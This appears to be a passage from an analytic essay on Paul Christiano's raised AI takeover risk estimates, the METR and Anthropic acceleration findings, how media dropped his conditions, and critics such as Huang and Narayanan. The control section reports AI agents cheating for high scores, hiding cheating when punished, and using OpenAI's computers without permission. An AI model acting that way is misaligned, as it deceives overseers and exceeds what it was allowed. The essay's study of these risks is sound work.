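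His tone and his description of what he had learned suggest that his estimate of the one-year risk rose from 4%, so the calculations below take 10% at face value. His wording leaves room for doubt, though. By ratio, 4% is closer to 10% than to 1%, so someone who compares small probabilities that way could have said "more like 10% than 1%" in September too.

The three-year risk is harder to compare, because he didn't replace the 15% with another number. "High risk" could mean 20% or 40%.

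The one-year window in the later estimate also starts two months later. If his September risk was spread evenly over the first year, and evenly over the two years after that, this shift adds only about a quarter of a percentage point.

### Dividing 10% by one third

Dividing the risk of takeover within a year by the chance of superintelligence within a year gives a rough conditional risk:

10% ÷ 1/3 = 30%

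The main problem is that the two figures rest on different assumptions. The one-third chance applies if nobody slows development, while the 10% seems to allow for a possible slowdown. If that possibility lowered the chance of superintelligence from 33% to 20%, the conditional risk would be 10/20, or 50%. If both figures were instead based on no slowdown, the takeover risk would be "significantly more" than 10%. At 15%, for example, the conditional risk would be 45%.

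Because both estimates have the same deadline, a superintelligence that arrives in the eleventh month has only a month left to take over, so the eventual risk would be higher than the one-year figure. But weaker AI might also be able to take over. If that accounted for two of the ten percentage points, dividing the remaining eight by a third would give 24%.

So 30% is only a rough guide, and Christiano's own conditional risk is probably higher. According to Patel, he thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. He hopes AI systems will help find a solution while they are rapidly improving.

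The coin flip is the overall risk if people build AI as fast as they can, so it includes the chance that superintelligence never arrives. It would equal the conditional risk only if building AI that fast were certain to produce superintelligence.

### The evidence he cited

Christiano's reasons fall into three groups: how soon very capable AI will arrive, whether people could control it, and the automation of AI research, which bears on both. The table also shows which evidence was new, because evidence he had already counted in September can't justify a higher number in November.

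| Evidence | Bears on | New since September? | Change it could justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| October's results in mathematics and computer science | Capability | Yes | Earlier dates, if AI research goes the same way |
| METR's and Anthropic's findings on the pace of progress | Capability | Yes | One-year risk up from 4% to perhaps 5.5–9.5% |
| Much better scores on freelance work | Capability | Partly | Somewhat earlier dates |
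| The July breaches | Mainly control | No | Little or none |
| Weak security at AI companies | Control | Probably not | Little or none |
| Immature risk assessment and governance | Control | Probably not | Little or none |
| AI doing more of the work of AI research | Both | Partly | Earlier dates, and a higher conditional risk if safeguards need calendar time |

In the podcast, as quoted by Mowshowitz, Christiano named two "large updates" from the previous two months: how well AI now does research in mathematics and computer science, and the reporting from METR and Anthropic on the pace of Anthropic's progress.

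He told his Toronto audience that AI had produced more advances in mathematics during October than had been made in the previous decade, and called this a warning shot. BetaKit (2026) reports that he then asked what would happen if the same happened in machine learning research. He granted that this research is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power, but companies are putting far more money and attention into automating it.

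According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that scores on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

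METR also warned that the index may overstate the real improvement because it covers tasks whose results are easy to check. People or software can also verify mathematical proofs, so both of Christiano's large updates assume that success at checkable work will carry over to the parts of AI research that are harder to judge. A third result he cited slightly supports this assumption. Infobae reports that on a benchmark of freelance jobs taking about ten hours each, AI systems now complete around 40% acceptably, up from under 2% a year ago.

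### How much of the rise the pace explains

In September, Christiano put the risk at 4% for one year and 15% for three. A straight line between those figures gives roughly 9.5% for two years. If AI progress is twice as fast as he then assumed, the next 12 months will bring what he had expected over 24. The faster pace could therefore explain nearly all of the rise to 10%, even if his view of how dangerous any given system is has not changed.

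But he had presumably already expected some acceleration. If his September figures assumed progress at 1.5 times the old rate, and he then learned that the rate was 1.9 times, he would expect the next 12 months to contain the progress he had previously expected to take about 15. By the same method, the risk would rise only to about 5.5%.

How much the METR report changed a forecast depends on what the forecaster expected. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz says that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so the finding of nearly 2 times greatly surprised him. Mowshowitz had expected something like it and changed his dates only slightly. He thinks those who made large revisions had ignored what the companies were already saying.

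Infobae reports that Christiano also raised his probability of a sustained acceleration from 50% to about two thirds in two months. If the risk were proportional to this probability, 4% would become 5.3%. The actual rise was larger, which makes sense if he also came to expect the acceleration sooner, because more of the danger would then fall within the one-year deadline.

These calculations omit the possibility that faster progress could also raise the risk of takeover if superintelligence arrives, by leaving less time for safeguards. Christiano hasn't published the chance he gave in September to superintelligence arriving within a year, but it might have been 13%. With a 30% risk of takeover if it arrived, the overall risk would have been about 4%. Raising the chance of arrival to 33% brings the overall risk to about 10%. If the faster pace also raised the risk of takeover after arrival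 to 40%, the overall risk would be about 13%.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in response to METR that how quickly AI progress accelerates "determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase". His post is reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is a reasonable claim about when the risks will come, but how large they will be also depends on what people do in the meantime.

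### What the control evidence does

The evidence about control helps explain why Christiano's risk estimate is high. If he trusted the companies' safeguards, even a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year might add very little to his estimate of takeover risk.

He used the July breaches to argue that training can teach AI agents to seek high scores by cheating, and that punishing them sometimes teaches them to cheat less visibly. In September he wrote that recent incidents had shown this danger was more than theoretical, so his 4% estimate already takes the breaches into account. They would justify raising it again only if he learned something new about them.

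Laboratory security affects whether people could slow down when they needed to. Christiano fears that if a company built a very powerful system and held it back, somebody would steal the system or the methods for building it, and the company would then be racing the thief. Suppose the risk is 10% with a careful slowdown and 50% without one, and theft defeats the slowdown half the time. The overall risk is then 30%. Better security could lower it even with no progress in alignment and no change in the date of superintelligence. He therefore wants companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets.

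His third worry is that risk assessment and governance are too immature for people to notice when things are going wrong. The METR report adds new evidence on this point. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that, in METR's view, Anthropic's public risk report of August understated the acceleration under way. A regulator relying on that document would have overestimated how much time was left. This could justify a somewhat higher conditional risk, but it is one report from one company.

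METR's findings are also not wholly independent of Christiano. Twyman, in *Why Humans Should Remain in the Loop*, notes that Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and co-wrote its investigation of the July breach. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* lists four authors for the report on Anthropic, and Cotra is not among them.

### How the conditions disappeared

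Christiano's coin-flip estimate was the one most often repeated without its condition. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reported that the figure covered three years and applied if AI labs "fail to take proactive steps". The article stressed that the estimate was conditional, but it changed the condition. Christiano was describing a world in which people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. A company could take few new safety measures and still be far from that extreme. He also gave no deadline for the estimate, although he had just been discussing the next three years.

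*Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano Converge on Urgent Three-Year Warnings* (Myle, 2026) kept the condition about speed but added the same deadline. Rob Wiblin, though sympathetic, also loosened the claim when he introduced the lectures for 80,000 Hours. He first gave the risk as perhaps 50% without significant additional precautions, then spoke of driving it "down from 50%", as if that were the present level. Christiano had said he hoped the probability was much lower because people won't build AI in the very fastest way.

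Other reports presented the risk as a prediction. Christiano said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* reported this as a warning that many people will most likely die in such an accident in the near future. Twyman went further, writing that Christiano had said most people will die from an AI-related event before the end of the decade.

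His sentence compares causes of death and contains no date. It also doesn't imply that most of the audience will die in an AI accident. If a person has a 25% chance of dying in an AI accident, a 20% chance of dying of heart disease and a smaller chance of dying of any other single cause, AI is her most likely cause of death, but she will probably die of something else.

"A high risk within three years" is easy to misread in the same way, because dropping the word "risk" from a headline turns the estimate into a prediction that a takeover will happen. Christiano put the three-year risk at 15% in September, which means he thought a takeover in that time was about six times less likely than no takeover. *Paul Christiano* (2026), an article on the Bulgarian news site Fakti, had an accurate but vague headline saying that AI "could" escape human control within three years and that many people could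 die. The article also noted that he has no quantitative model.

Some readers took the risk estimate mainly as news about capability. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, wrote that the podcast gave him further reason to shorten his own timelines. His summary is careful about the uncertainty. Christiano does expect powerful AI much sooner than he used to. In Patel's 2023 interview, *Preventing an AI Takeover*, he put the probability at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. The new episode's title is also about capability, since it says that AIs that "can" overthrow the government could be 12 months away. Whether such AIs would try, and whether anyone could stop them, are separate questions.

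### Hinton takes up the shorter date

Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who hosted the lectures, had been telling people that AI might become smarter than humans within ten years. Freedom Bunker (2026) quotes him as saying that Christiano thinks "this stuff might happen in the next 18 months". Hinton called this terrifying and planned to tell European Union leaders about it at a meeting in Dublin two days later.

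It isn't entirely clear which forecast he was referring to. The 18 months match Christiano's second lecture, in which, BetaKit reported, he saw "material risk" of a takeover within six to 18 months. Hinton's ten years had referred to AI becoming smarter than people. Christiano's timeframe for a takeover risk may therefore have become a possible arrival date for smarter-than-human AI, although his one-third chance of superintelligence within a year would support the shorter date anyway.

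Hinton has put the risk that AI escapes control and wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that in September he told the BBC a 10% risk of extinction seemed "a not unreasonable estimate", in response to Hubinger's forecast for the next decade. The earlier date is a reason to raise the ten-year estimate, but not the 10% to 20% range if that range has no deadline. Infobae reports that Hinton still thinks people can avoid these risks and have time to act.

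### The critics

Jensen Huang made his best-known objection in September, before Christiano's November figures, and directed it at Hinton. Freedom Bunker reports that Huang called a 10% estimate "not grounded on science" and said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong.

Christiano concedes much of the first point. He said in Toronto that there is no quantitative model for a takeover and no set of similar past events to count, so any number is "an expression of someone's subjective opinion". In September he had also said his figures were meant to convey roughly how big he thinks the problem is. The estimates are too subjective for the difference between 4% and 10% to count as a measurement.

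The lack of a model is no reason to prefer low estimates to high ones, though. Huang's own "zero chance" of the world ending by 2030 has no better scientific basis, and he expresses far more certainty. His point about failed predictions is a stronger objection to Hinton's dates than to a view of what people could control.

According to Antena 3, AI researcher and author Gary Marcus thinks AI could worsen cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation, but sees no credible near-term scenario in which humanity dies out. Christiano could accept that and still expect a takeover, since his definition of one doesn't require human extinction. Infobae also cites Gizmodo's point that some AI safety organisations raise money and that urgency helps them do it, though Gizmodo thought it cynical to consider only that motive.

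Others disagree about the date. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Replacing a 50% chance with Erdil's 20% would cut the near-term part of a risk estimate by more than half, if the conditional risk stayed the same. But the two also disagreed about how well future AI systems would treat people and how reassuring it is that current ones mostly seem nice, and shorter timelines wouldn't resolve that.

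Prakash Narayanan, who co-hosts a show about AI, told Shapira in *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050* that he expects recursive self-improvement within a year, which is close to Christiano's date. He nevertheless puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero". He argues that competition among many AIs, in a market where somebody has to pay for every data centre, will stop any one of them from taking control of the future. He also doubts that self-improvement will be as powerful as others fear.

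Competition might well stop a single AI from dominating the rest, but it wouldn't necessarily leave people in charge. Christiano's definition of takeover would cover a world run by many rival AI systems. The agents in July also used OpenAI's computers without permission, so an AI may not always have to pay for the computers it uses. Narayanan puts the risk at exactly zero no matter when powerful AI arrives, so no report on the pace of progress could raise his estimate.
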